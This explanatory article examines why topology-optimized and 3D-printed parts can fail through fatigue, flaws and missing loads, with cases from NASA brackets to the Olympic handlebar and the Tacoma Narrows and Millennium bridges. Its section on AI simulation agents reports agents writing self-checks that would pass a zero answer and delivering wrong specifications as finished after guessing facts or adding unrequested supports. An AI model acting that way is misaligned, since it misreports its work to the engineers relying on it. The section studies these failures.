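The cells in the optimization are too coarse to capture stress peaks near bolts and other interfaces, so the guide requires a finer analysis before anyone makes the part. The engineer shrinks the cells until the stress changes by less than about 5 percent, and then calculates

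margin = allowable stress / (required factor × calculated stress) − 1.

The required factor is generally 1.25 for yield, where the metal bends permanently, and 1.4 for ultimate strength, where it breaks. A design passes with any positive margin.

The result can depend on which stress the engineer uses. In one of the guide's examples, the calculated stress is 232.5 megapascals at a bolted surface and 83 megapascals one cell away. McClelland considers the lower figure generally acceptable, because the model treats the bolted surface as infinitely rigid and so exaggerates the stress there. For an aluminum with an assumed yield strength of 240 megapascals, the lower figure gives a comfortable margin of 1.31, while the higher one gives a failing margin of −0.17.

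A vibration analysis then confirms that the part's lowest natural frequency is high enough, for example above 100 Hz for small components. Allowable stresses for machined metal come from an established handbook. The strength of printed metal varies with the machine and process, so printed flight parts need allowable stresses based on tests and may need scans for internal flaws. Specialists also run a dynamic analysis of flight parts.

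The guide does not mention fatigue, but it says that a project's requirements override its advice, so a project may still require a fatigue analysis. The table compares the inputs to the optimization with what the guide's later checks add.

| Influence | In the optimization | In the later checks | Missing unless someone adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch acceleration | One steady load per axis | Stress margins; dynamic analysis for flight parts | Loads outside the assumed range |
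| Local stress peaks | Only those larger than a cell | Finer stress analysis | Peaks at flaws or rough surfaces |
| Repeated loads | Nothing | Natural frequencies, but not crack growth | A load history and fatigue data |
| Misuse and handling | Forces that someone lists, such as an astronaut's kick | Stresses from those same forces | Drops, or use of the part as a handle |
| Heat | Conducting paths that the engineer preserves | Thermal analysis; distortion of precise optics | Loss of strength at high temperature |
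| Wear | Nothing | Nothing | Loss of material where parts rub |
| Assembly error | Room for bolts and tools | Inspection of holes and surfaces | A loose bolt or a part forced into place |

### NASA's results, and why its brackets are a favorable case

McClelland's *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* directly compares conventional and generative design of a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg mirror assembly through a parachute shock of 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways. Its target mass was 0.2 kg, and its lowest natural frequency had to exceed 100 Hz. Two expert engineers spent two days on the conventional design. With generative design, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements, and the software ran for about an hour.

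The engineers' third version achieved 240 Hz of natural frequency per kilogram. The generated designs achieved 740 when milled and 885 when printed, and their maximum stresses were seven and nine times lower. NASA uses this example to claim a more than tenfold reduction in development time and cost and a more than threefold improvement in structural performance. The comparison leaves out the engineers' fourth version, which met the requirements but was not easy to manufacture. McClelland reports similar gains in 20 other applications, and the guide says that a generated part can usually weigh a half to a third as much as a traditional one. McClelland's *Evolved Structures*, a summary for planetary missions, describes development times falling from months to days and lists the Dragonfly and Mars Sample Return missions among planned uses.

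In tests of the EXCITE brackets, the model predicted natural frequency much more accurately than strength. Measured frequencies were within 3 percent of the calculated ones. Failure loads were generally more than 200 percent higher than predicted, so the errors were on the safe side. But the model also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the milled one NASA tested, and the milled one was significantly stronger. An optimizer set to choose the strongest version would therefore have picked the wrong one. Natural frequency depends on the stiffness of the whole part, whereas strength depends on small regions and on the exact material, where the model is least reliable.

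McClelland argues that the process adds no risk, partly because fewer handovers between designers, analysts and manufacturers mean fewer mistakes. Fewer handovers plausibly reduce errors in passing on information, but each handover also gave another person a chance to notice a missing requirement, so the argument holds only if the later checks are kept.

Many spaceflight brackets suit the method for reasons that don't apply to most products. Their most severe loads usually come during a launch that lasts minutes, and engineers have long measured those loads. After launch, a typical bracket carries little load, and on an uncrewed craft nobody drops it or leans on it. Most Goddard structures need stiffness more than strength, which keeps stresses low and helps prevent fatigue. Projects can also afford to analyze and test each part. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, cost $1.7 million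 per kilogram by McClelland's figures.

A motorcycle's swing arm, which holds the rear wheel, is a harder case. In *Lightning Strikes Twice*, Simpson, Hatfield and Markovic describe two attempts to redesign one for the manufacturer Lightning. They note that a linear static analysis assumes loads of constant size and direction, constant material properties, and small deformations. The load on a swing arm changes with every bump. In the first attempt, the software offered so few kinds of load that the team had to approximate the real ones. In the second, the team took the loads from a simulation based on criteria Lightning supplied. They also enlarged the obstacle around the rear sprocket, because Lightning fits sprockets of different sizes to different bikes. The original model contained only one size, so someone had to know about the others and allow for them.

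### Methods that include uncertain loads and fatigue

Researchers have begun to move some of the missing influences into the optimization itself. Irastorza-Valera and Saucedo-Mora (2025), in *Probabilistic combination of loads in topology optimization designs via cumulative damage criteria*, allow for loads that alternate, loads that vary randomly in size and position, and occasional impacts, as well as constant ones. Their approach draws on Miner's rule, a standard way to add up fatigue damage:

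γ = Σ n_m / N_m.

Here n_m is the number of load cycles a part undergoes at stress level m, and N_m is the number it could survive at that level alone. The rule predicts failure when γ reaches 1. If a bracket undergoes 200,000 cycles at a level where it could survive 1,000,000, and 5,000 at a level where it could survive 10,000, then γ = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

With one cycle per load, their score reduces to

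c = (1/γ) Σ γ_i p_i c_i,

where c_i is the compliance under load i, p_i is the probability of that load, γ_i is a measure of the damage it does, and γ is the sum of the γ_i. Compliance grows with the square of the force. If the damage terms are equal, an impact five times as strong as the everyday load, with a hundredth of its probability, therefore gets a quarter of its weight. That may be too little if the impact is what would break the part. The method also needs someone to name each kind of load and estimate its frequency.

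A fatigue limit can instead be a constraint that every design must satisfy. Chen, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-constrained Topology Optimization for Metamaterial Microstructure Design*, apply several such limits to metamaterials, which get their properties from a repeated fine structure. Their method covers failure after many load cycles but assumes that every cycle is the same size, whereas loads from road bumps and launch vibrations vary.

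### AI agents that set up simulations

AI agents can now write the specification as well as run the optimization. *TO-Master*, for example, turns a description in ordinary language into a topology-optimization problem and shows the user the supports and loads for confirmation. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fills in missing numerical parameters from standard practice. But a standard value may be wrong for an unusual part, and the user may not know that there was a choice to make.

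Published success rates for simulation agents often measure whether a calculation finished. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports that 1,339 of 1,369 runs succeeded, or 97.8 percent. Most of the failures came from invalid boundary conditions, insufficient memory or numerical divergence, which tend to stop a run, whereas a load pointing the wrong way usually lets it finish. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, found that most benchmarks check only that the code runs. On a set of 110 fluid-flow problems, scores based on execution differed from those based on the computed fields by about 20 percentage points in some configurations. Their best agent solved 106 of the 110 when scored on the computed fields, but only 5 of 15 in another set, which required a specified quantity to be within 10 percent of the correct value.

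Agents also make numerical errors. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from 2025 and earlier chose settings such as grid spacing. The models succeeded in 45 to 62 percent of tasks on the first guess and 66 to 81 percent with up to ten trials. Newer models do well at the harder job of writing the simulation code, but not consistently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 demanding finite-element tasks. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 77.1 percent chance of succeeding in all three.

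Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 cases in which agents submitted wrong code after their own checks. The tests covered too few conditions in 73.1 percent of these cases and shared an error or an unverified assumption with the code in 28.5 percent. One agent allowed an error larger than the displacement it was supposed to calculate, so an answer of zero would have passed. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source, the chance of three successes in a row rose to 88.8 percent. But both models worked from the same detailed specification, so this arrangement offers little protection against an omission in that specification.

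Yang and Wang (2026) tested that earlier step in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*. They wrote 50 design briefs, of which 40 were complete, seven lacked a necessary fact and three described impossible problems. Working from text alone, GPT-6.1-Sol gave the right specification or refusal for 37 and delivered one wrong specification as finished. With tools for building and inspecting the geometry, it got 44 right but delivered six wrong specifications as finished. In five of the six it had guessed a missing fact, and in the sixth it had added unrequested solid supports. One wrong specification led to a part with 164 percent more compliance under the intended load. Three others led to parts that seemed slightly stiffer than intended because they used more material than the brief allowed.

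All six passed all the system's automatic rules, which look for faults such as a part that is free to move or a load attached to nothing. When Yang and Wang then deliberately inserted faults, the rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written to detect, but only 21 of 226 that changed the intended problem while leaving it solvable. With the rules switched off, the solver certified a design whose load acted on a region that had to stay empty, because the tiny stiffness E_min that SIMP gives to empty cells made the equations solvable.

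Letting the agent ask questions brought its score to 50 out of 50. A program that held the correct answers replied to its 59 questions, 45 of which were about briefs that were already complete. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 asked seven questions and scored 46. Two of its four errors were guesses at a missing load, and the other two were mistakes with units. An engineer would probably answer less reliably than the program did, and could not supply a load they had never considered.

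## Why optimized parts have broken: fatigue, manufacturing defects and missing loads

An omission in a specification causes harm only once someone makes the part and loads it, and engineers have published little about that stage. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of single components, and only a few accounts describe failures in service, so nobody can say how often optimized parts break. Manufacturers also have little reason to publicize failures, and those that become known may be unusual.

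3D printing and optimization often go together because a printer can build the branching shapes that optimizers produce. But people can also print parts designed without an optimizer, and the table separates printing from optimization.

| Part | How it got its shape | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod for a racing engine | Topology optimization | Fatigue tests of seven printed rods |
| Bicycle crank | Topology optimization, then redrawn by hand | Stiffness and fatigue tests of printed cranks |
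| Aircraft cabin bracket | Topology optimization | Simulation only |
| Olympic handlebar | 3D printing only; no account mentions an optimizer | Failure in a race, then an investigation |
| Jet engine bracket | Public design contest, with 3D-printed finalists | Strength tests of ten brackets |

Nobody who reported these five cases called them generative design.

### Strong enough once

A connecting rod joins an engine's piston to its crankshaft, and the piston pushes and pulls on it with every turn of the crankshaft. In *Fatigue testing and end of life investigation of a topology optimized connecting rod*, Cecchel, Razavi and colleagues (2022) tested a racing-engine rod printed in the titanium alloy Ti6Al4V. Instead of the usual solid shank, it has several thin branches with oil channels running through them. It weighs 45 percent less than a forged steel rod and 15 percent less than a forged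 titanium one.

Cecchel and colleagues tested a printed rod under a realistic engine load, alternating between 29 kN of tension and 77 kN of compression, and it broke after 58,488 cycles. They estimated that the conventional forged rod would last about 10 million. In a four-stroke engine running at 10,000 revolutions a minute, the burning gas pushes on each rod 5,000 times a minute, so the printed rod would last about 12 minutes at full load. A conventional strength calculation does not predict this failure, because the calculated stress peaks at about 490 megapascals, excluding the area around the bolt heads, and the metal yields at 900.

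All seven tests were on printed rods, so the figure for the forged rod does not come from a side-by-side comparison. Only one test used the realistic load. For the other six, the team lowered the load and kept the ratio of compression to tension the same. At 69 percent of the realistic load, two rods lasted about 330,000 and 340,000 cycles. At 62 percent, two lasted about 745,000 and 1,040,000. At 52 percent, two were still whole when the tests stopped at 2 million. Engine designers normally want a connecting rod to last indefinitely, which for this one would mean cutting the load roughly in half.

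Engineers describe such results with a power law,

N = A / S^k,

where N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the load, A is a constant and k is the slope of the line on a logarithmic plot. The five rods that broke give k = 5.53. At that slope, raising the load by 10 percent shortens the life by about 40 percent. A yield limit contains nothing of the kind. It separates loads that bend the part from loads that don't, and says the same thing about the first cycle as about the millionth.

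To explain why the rod broke so early, Cecchel and colleagues first point to its rough surface, which had defects 130 to 200 micrometers deep. In their conclusion, they give at least as much weight to its shape. The cracks began in a notch that the optimizer had created where the branched middle meets the larger end. The broken surface showed no internal flaw. The stress analysis had marked this notch as one of three critical places, but the stress varied over a wider range at the other two, so the calculated stress alone would not have identified where the rod broke. The rough surface probably determined the location. Cecchel and colleagues recommend including some evaluation of fatigue in the optimization itself.

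A bicycle crank, the arm that carries the pedal, failed in much the same way. In *Design & Manufacture of a High-Performance Bicycle Crank by Additive Manufacturing*, McEwen, Cooper and colleagues (2018) used topology optimization to find a stiff, light shape, redrew it for printing, and made it in the same alloy. The crank did well on weight and stiffness. It weighed 155 grams and bent 7.0 mm under a test load, compared with 7.67 mm for a 175-gram Shimano crank and 6.91 mm for a 125-gram Cannondale.

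The safety standard for bicycles requires cranks to withstand 100,000 applications of a force of 1,800 newtons. The two printed cranks that McEwen and colleagues tested broke in the same place, after 2,370 and 2,620 applications. They had known about this test from the start and used its force in their load cases, but not its number of repetitions. They limited the stress in the design to the yield stress, 860 megapascals, whereas an earlier thesis on the same alloy, which they cite afterwards, suggests staying below 250 megapascals for that many cycles. They had left the surface unfinished to test the worst case. A smoother crank would have lasted longer, but it would have needed to last about 40 times longer to meet the standard.

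### Identical parts with very different lives

The ordinary strength of printed metal can be quite repeatable. The alloy in the connecting rod, for example, yielded at 900 megapascals, give or take 7. The fatigue life of printed metal is less repeatable.

Berez, Sheridan and Saldaña, in *Extreme variation in fatigue*, printed stainless-steel specimens in four identical builds, using one lot of fresh powder and the machine maker's own settings. They machined and polished off the rough skin, then pulled 45 specimens repeatedly to the same stress, 76 percent of the yield strength. The first to break lasted 21,546 cycles and the last lasted 1,766,801, or 82 times as long. One more was still whole at 3.9 million. The standard deviation of the lives was 194 percent of their average, compared with 25 to 75 percent in typical fatigue tests.

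Of the specimens that broke, the shortest-lived and the longest-lived came from the same build. Fatigue life varied with a specimen's position in the machine but did not differ systematically between the four builds. Earlier researchers had suggested that this might happen because spatter from the melting metal lands on the powder in some places and fumes weaken the laser beam. A designer who tests a few specimens from a good position will give the optimizer a fatigue strength that is true only of that position. The NASA guide's requirement for test-based strengths in printed flight parts is sound, but the test pieces have to come from the positions where the parts will be printed.

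Results from different laboratories vary even more. Mohr, in *Assessment of Literature on Fatigue Performance of Additively Manufactured Metals*, compared published tests of Ti6Al4V and found fatigue lives that differed by a factor of more than 100 in seemingly similar conditions. Some specimens lasted as long as others while carrying four times the stress. The data made sense only after Mohr sorted it by what controlled the failure: flaws throughout the metal, flaws at the surface, flaws just below it, or the grain structure of sound metal. The remedy depends on which of these is responsible. Machining helps greatly when the flaws are at the surface, but when they run all through the part it exposes new ones.

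The problem extends beyond titanium and steel. *A holistic review on fatigue properties of additively manufactured metals* (2023) cites tests in which printed Inconel 718, a nickel alloy, had shorter fatigue lives than the conventional alloy after the same heat treatment. However, Cecchel and colleagues note that suitable finishing can bring printed metal up to the fatigue life of its conventional counterpart. The data an optimizer takes from a materials table don't show whether a particular printed part will last that long.

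### Why the largest flaw governs

A pore or pit concentrates stress around itself, and repeated loads may start a crack there. Whether the crack keeps growing depends on the size of the flaw and on the stress. One growing crack is enough to break the part, even if all the other pores are harmless.

The Japanese engineer Yukitaka Murakami found a formula for the stress at which this happens. In the form that Boursier Niutta, Tridello and colleagues (2022), in *Defect-Driven topology optimization for fatigue design of additive manufacturing structures*, use, it is

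s = C (H + 120) / d^(1/6) × ((1 − R)/2)^(0.226 + H/10,000).

Here s is the stress amplitude, in megapascals, below which a crack will not grow from the flaw. H is the metal's Vickers hardness. The flaw size d, in micrometers, is the square root of the flaw's area projected onto a plane perpendicular to the stress. C is 1.41 for a flaw at the surface and 1.56 for one inside. R is the lowest stress in the cycle divided by the highest. When the load reverses fully, R is −1 and the last factor equals 1.

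For a titanium alloy with a hardness of 350 under fully reversed load, a surface flaw of 50 micrometers gives

s = 1.41 × 470 / 50^(1/6) = 345 megapascals,

and one of 300 micrometers gives

s = 1.41 × 470 / 300^(1/6) = 256 megapascals.

A flaw six times as large therefore reduces fatigue strength by about a quarter. If life depends on stress as steeply as it did for the connecting rod, the part will last about a fifth as many cycles.

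The connecting rod also provides a rough check of the formula. For a hardness of 350 and flaw sizes equal to the depths of the surface defects, the formula gives a limit at the notch of about 255 to 275 megapascals. At the realistic load, the stress amplitude there was 302 megapascals, so the rod would have failed the formula's check even though it met the yield stress criterion. At 62 percent of that load, the amplitude was only about 187 megapascals, which is below the formula's limit, yet both rods broke. Many rough spots side by side in a notch may act like one much larger flaw. Using the formula is much better than ignoring flaws, but it can still overestimate the limit.

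Nobody knows in advance how large the worst flaw in a part will be, but it tends to be larger in a larger part, which offers more places for one. Boursier Niutta and colleagues estimate it from measurements on samples with

d = m + b [ln(V/V₀) − ln(−ln F)],

where V is the volume of metal under tension, V₀ is the volume of the samples, m and b describe the flaws in them, and F is the probability that the part's largest flaw is no bigger than d. For their printing process, m is about 61 micrometers, b about 60, and V₀ is 5,000 cubic millimeters.

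The permitted stress depends on the volume, which the optimizer is still choosing, so the program repeats the calculation. It first assumes the volume of the uncut block, which gives a permitted stress of 440 megapascals, and optimizes the part. The optimized part has less metal under tension, so its worst flaw should be smaller, and the permitted stress rises to 483 megapascals. The next two rounds give 490 and 490.4, and the program stops.

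### A bracket redesigned around its flaws

The part is a bracket that holds the overhead lockers in an aircraft cabin. Twelve rivets fix it to the fuselage, and the lockers hang from two pins. The original, milled from aluminum, weighs 160 grams. Boursier Niutta and colleagues looked for the lightest printed titanium version under several rules about fatigue. The table gives the highest tension in each design under ordinary service loads, and the tension allowable given its flaws.

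| Fatigue rule in the optimization | Mass | Highest tension | Allowed with flaws | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the yield limit | 119.3 g | about 1,000 MPa | 494 MPa | Two separate pieces |
| Limit for flawless metal | 123.7 g | 560 MPa | 492 MPa | Two separate pieces |
| Limit that accounts for flaws | 133.4 g | 490 MPa | 490 MPa | One piece |

With no fatigue rule, the optimizer saved a quarter of the weight, but the part was stressed to twice what its flaws would allow. The fatigue rule for flawless metal lowered the stress a good deal but not enough. Both designs cut the bracket in two, with one pin on each half. The third design, which accounted for flaws, kept a few thin bars between the halves because they reduce the stress around some of the rivets. An engineer looking at the lighter designs might well have thought the bars were waste. They account for much of the third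 design's extra weight, but it is still 17 percent lighter than the aluminum bracket.

All of these results come from simulation. The reported limits correspond roughly to the median worst flaw, so about half of the printed brackets would contain a larger one. For a flaw that only one bracket in a hundred would exceed, the same formulas give a limit of about 410 megapascals instead of 490. However, the method also makes the limits more cautious by assuming that the worst flaw is at the surface in the most highly stressed spot. Only 136 of the model's small cells carry more than 400 megapascals, so a real flaw would seldom be in one of them. The designers used no safety factor, and a production bracket would need one.

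The choice of fatigue criterion is uncertain. Chen and colleagues, who put fatigue limits into the design of repeated fine structures, warn that different criteria can lead to markedly different predictions. They regard the optimized shape as a preliminary result that still needs extensive finishing and physical tests.

### A missing load at the Tokyo Olympics

The designers of the rod and the crank knew the loads but left out their repetition, whereas a handlebar used at the Tokyo Olympics was designed for the wrong load. It snapped off on August 2, 2021, during qualifying for the men's team pursuit, and the Australian cyclist Alex Porter fell face-first onto the track at about 65 km/h. The part was a *base bar*, the section that bolts to the front fork and that the rider grips at the start. Bastion Cycles, a Melbourne company, had 3D-printed it in titanium.

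According to an article reposted in Zeno Cycle Parts' *Revealed*, the team needed a special bar because Porter's knees hit the standard one after the team changed its starting technique and moved to smaller frames to reduce air resistance. The bicycle's maker quoted 32,500 Australian dollars for a new bar and did not guarantee that it would arrive in time. The team turned to Bastion for a bar 35 mm longer and cut the schedule for designing and making it from ten months to four.

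AusCycling, the sport's national body, commissioned John Baker, a mechanical and aeronautical engineer, to investigate the handlebar failure. Cyclingnews' *Inadequate specification and fatigue testing key to Australia's Olympic handlebar failure* quotes his summary, in which he names an inadequate specification as the prime cause. Riders subjected the bar to about one and a half times the specified force. Bastion had designed, made and tested the bar as the team asked. The bar met the specification but was about 65 percent as strong as the race required.

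The break was a fatigue failure. According to road.cc, Baker traced it to a point just in front of the forward bolt hole, where the high forces of each race start had damaged the bar over a fairly small number of cycles. A raised area of 0.29 mm next to the bolt increased the stress there. Baker did not think the raised area was decisive, because at those forces the bar would otherwise have failed somewhere else.

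The specified force came from an international standard. In *The road to olympic failure is paved in poor risk management*, Bryce and Dowling (2024) analyze the failure described in Baker's report as one of safety culture. They point out that the standard covers city and trekking bicycles as well as racing ones, and that an Olympic rider leaving the start can produce almost 1.5 times the standard's test force. An Olympic start was therefore outside the standard's range of validity.

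The same standard called for 200,000 cycles of fatigue testing. The team's performance systems manager reduced this to 50,000 and, Bryce and Dowling report, said that "in-service riding" would prove the bar's durability. Someone had already warned the manager about fatigue in titanium. Nobody ran the other 150,000 cycles, even after the pandemic delayed the Games by a year and left ample time to do so.

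It is tempting to conclude that the full test would have prevented the crash. The connecting rod's slope gives a feel for the numbers. At k = 5.53, a load 1.5 times as large shortens life by a factor of

1.5^5.53 = 9.4.

A bar that could just survive 200,000 cycles at the specified force would then last about 21,000 at the real one, and a bar that could just survive 50,000 would last about 5,300. These figures are only illustrative, because the slope comes from five rods of a different shape, and parts that fail after few cycles often follow a different line. They do suggest that both the test length and the specified force mattered. A longer test would have required a more durable bar, but it would still have applied the wrong force. Somebody had to measure the force riders put on a handlebar at the start of a race to find that error.

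Designers who save weight by hand also use up spare strength, so this kind of failure doesn't depend on 3D printing. Bryce and Dowling list twelve other failures and recalls of handlebars and steering parts between 2012 and 2023, including the carbon fiber bars that broke under Bradley Wiggins and Rohan Dennis in 2016.

A year after the crash, AusCycling withdrew another set of pursuit handlebars on the day of a race at the Commonwealth Games, because tests had shown that riders could not use them safely. In his scathing article *AusCycling, incapable of following its own recommendations* (2022), the journalist Rob Arnold treats this as proof that the organization had learned nothing. It seems at least as fair to conclude that it had learned something, since this time tests found the problem before the race. The riders used ordinary drop handlebars and finished first and second.

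### Brackets that held

Light parts do not always break, and one public contest produced a good deal of evidence for this. In 2013 General Electric and the engineering community GrabCAD invited anyone to redesign a jet engine bracket that ground crews use when handling the engine. The aim was to make it 30 percent lighter without losing strength or stiffness. Nearly 700 designs came in from 56 countries. GE (2013) reports that its engineers printed ten finalists in a titanium alloy and pulled each one along its axis with between 8,000 and 9,500 pounds of force (about 36 to 42 kN). One broke, and the other nine went on to a twisting test.

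The winning design, by the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, weighed 327 grams against 2,033 for the original, a reduction of nearly 84 percent. Kurniawan took the idea from the H-beam, which carries both vertical and horizontal loads, so he may not have used an optimizer. But he was solving the same kind of problem that optimization software is given, with stated loads and a prize for low weight, and his part held. Very large savings can be real when the loads are known and the test applies them. NASA's brackets, which were several times stronger than predicted, also support this.

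Such a test shows less than it may seem to. GE apparently pulled one copy of each design. That is reasonable evidence of ordinary strength, which varies little from copy to copy, but it would be almost worthless as evidence of fatigue life, which varies widely between identical specimens. GE's account mentions no fatigue test. If the bracket stays on the engine in flight, the engine will shake it for thousands of hours, and neither the pull nor the twist imitates that. They also leave out heat, corrosion, a dropped tool, and lifting at an angle the contest did not consider. The bicycle crank could have passed a test of this kind, since it held its full load the first time and more than 2,000 times after that.

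## Engineering cases in which a neglected effect took over

Engineers knew fatigue was dangerous long before the printed connecting rod and the bicycle crank broke. Some of the best-known engineering failures came instead from effects that capable people had reason to ignore, because the effects had made no visible difference to earlier designs of the same kind.

### How success can bring a minor effect to the fore

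In "Structural accidents and their causes" (1977), the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker looked for what large bridge failures had in common. Brady recounts in *The 30 year failure cycle* that they examined 143 accidents and found a recurring pattern. The designer had provided all the strength that accepted methods called for, and the bridge fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had mattered little to strength or stability in early bridges of the type became the governing one as the bridges grew larger.

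An example with invented numbers shows how a neglected effect can cause failures without warning. Suppose the load that designers calculate grows in proportion to the span, while an effect they neglect grows with the cube of the span. If the neglected effect is 1 percent of the calculated load in the first bridge, it will be 4 percent at twice the span, 25 percent at five times and 49 percent at seven times. Designers who provide 50 percent more strength than the calculated load requires will lose no bridges until the span is about seven times the original, so they will have a long record of success by the time their method fails.

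| Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways; the ties added compression instead of reserve strength |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Truss | Wind load far above the designer's allowance |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Cantilever | Compression members buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Motion driven by wind |
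| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia, 1970 | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled because of small errors of shape and stresses left by welding |

The box girders had the same sensitivity to small flaws that weakens thin shells. Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history who made the study widely known, describes the Dee Bridge in *Past and Future Failures* (Petroski, 2004). The government's inspector disliked that form of girder but passed the bridge in 1846, apparently because so many like it had already succeeded. The Tay Bridge fits the pattern less well, since none of its spans was longer than others of the time and its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it. The president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained, which suggests poor work more than over-refinement.

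The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this pattern only as a point for discussion, and suggested that one generation of engineers might fail to pass on its knowledge to the next. Petroski went further and in 1993 named the cable-stayed bridge as the type most likely to fail around 2000. Many cable-stayed bridges did vibrate and needed dampers, but by 2004 no completed one had suffered a catastrophic failure. Petroski then counted London's Millennium Bridge as a failure, though it swayed but did not fall, and in *Patterns of Failure* (Petroski, 2006) put the next failure at about 2030. When the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that it might still be in the range. He later excluded it because its connecting plates were simply too thin.

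The supposed thirty-year pattern in bridge failures is hard to refute because it can count the closure of a footbridge while omitting a deadly collapse. Åkesson's *Understanding Bridge Collapses* has chapters on collapses in 1957, 1958 and 1962, well away from any of the pattern's dates. Its list also yields another series, 1847, 1876, 1907, 1938 and 1969, whose gaps of 29, 31, 31 and 31 years are more regular than those in the original. The thirty-year interval probably comes from choosing a few failures from many, and the account of how minor effects take over doesn't depend on it.

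### Tacoma Narrows: a theory with no term for motion

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a center span of 2,800 feet (853 m), then the third longest in the world, but only two lanes. Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer, first designed it with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep. The federal agency helping to pay for it made the state hire a more prominent consultant, Leon Moisseiff. He replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep, cutting the estimated cost from $11 million to $7 million. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives the depth of the girders as 1/350 of the span, compared with 1/209 for the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and 1/168 for the Golden Gate. The width was 1/72 of the span, compared with 1/31 for the Bronx-Whitestone and 1/47 for the Golden Gate.

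Moisseiff relied on *deflection theory*, in which the cables and the deck carry loads together. A heavy cable under high tension resists being pulled out of shape, so a long bridge seems to need little stiffening of its own. Three engineers who reviewed the design in August 1938 agreed, in a report quoted in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022). They had not had time to check the stresses but had full confidence in Moisseiff, and they thought the span could be considerably longer at the same width. They thought only drivers' tolerance for sideways movement limited how narrow the bridge could be. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, recommended considering a wider bridge, though he admitted he was not qualified to check so long a span.

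The theory treated wind as a steady sideways push. It left out the forces that a deck creates by moving through the air. A much simplified equation for the up-and-down or twisting movement x of a deck is

m x″ + (c − a) x′ + k x = 0,

where m is the mass, k the stiffness, c the damping that drains energy from the movement, and a the rate at which the wind feeds energy in. The size of the movement changes in proportion to exp(−(c − a)t / 2m). If a is greater than c, the slightest movement grows until something breaks or some other effect limits it. In a static calculation the velocity x′ is zero, so c and a both drop out, and no amount of precision about k and the loads will reveal the danger.

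There was plenty of warning. The deck moved during construction, and drivers later came to feel it bounce. Even Eldridge, who had opposed Moisseiff's changes, told a newspaper that the bouncing did not affect the bridge's safety. On November 7, 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute. It then suddenly began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. Most of the center span fell about an hour later.

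The federal board of inquiry, whose conclusions Griggs reprints, found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces engineers usually considered. It blamed the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and too little capacity to absorb dynamic forces. The board thought a slipping cable band had probably set off the twisting, but engineers still argue about this. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) traces the twisting to the structure's nonlinear behavior, with no need for an aerodynamic explanation. According to Griggs, every theory includes the span's length, shallowness, narrowness and lightness as contributing factors.

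According to WSDOT, wind wrecked or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling stiffened the Brooklyn Bridge against this danger. His generation's trusses and stays worked so well that later engineers saw no wind failures and came to regard the stiffening as unnecessary. The 1950 replacement for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge has trusses 33 feet deep and open gratings in the deck. The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests on a model of any bridge built with federal money.

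### The London Millennium Bridge: walkers who react to the deck

The designers of London's Millennium Bridge met the same kind of feedback, driven by pedestrians instead of wind. The footbridge has a 144 m center span and unusually flat cables, which rise only 2.3 m over that distance. Engineers knew that walkers push sideways as well as down, but the sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical one, and they expected a crowd walking out of step to produce a negligible response. When the bridge opened on June 10, 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at once, it swayed so much that many had to hold on to the sides, and it closed two days later.

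Two of the bridge's engineers, Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of the firm Arup, describe what they did next in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. They sent crowds across the closed bridge and measured the response. The average sideways force from one walker was proportional to the sideways velocity V of the deck:

F = K V.

Such a force acts like the wind's a in the equation for Tacoma. With N walkers the net damping is c − NK, if position along the deck is ignored, so the critical number is

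N = c / K.

Any sway dies out when the number of people walking is below the critical number, but above it the sway grows until they can no longer walk normally. A crowd slightly below the critical number therefore produces no warning signs, and Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith conclude that good past performance is no guide to the effect of a larger crowd.

According to their figures, a crowd of two people per square meter required damping of more than 20 percent of critical for the slowest sideways motion of the center span. Critical damping is the level at which a disturbed structure returns to rest without swinging. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) puts the measured damping at about 1 percent. The damping required is proportional to the number of people, so 1 percent was enough for about one person per ten square meters. The opening-day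 crowd peaked at 13 to 15 times that density.

Arup attributed the Millennium Bridge's sway to people finding it easier to walk in time with a moving deck, so that their pushes add up. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, think that any falling into step is a result of the sway, not its cause. In their example, two people have opposite feet on the ground, and their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves left, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's straightens and pushes less. The resulting net push acts, on average, in the direction the deck is already moving. Damping solves the problem on either account. But if Belykh and colleagues are right, a designer can't rule out the problem by showing that a crowd will not walk in step.

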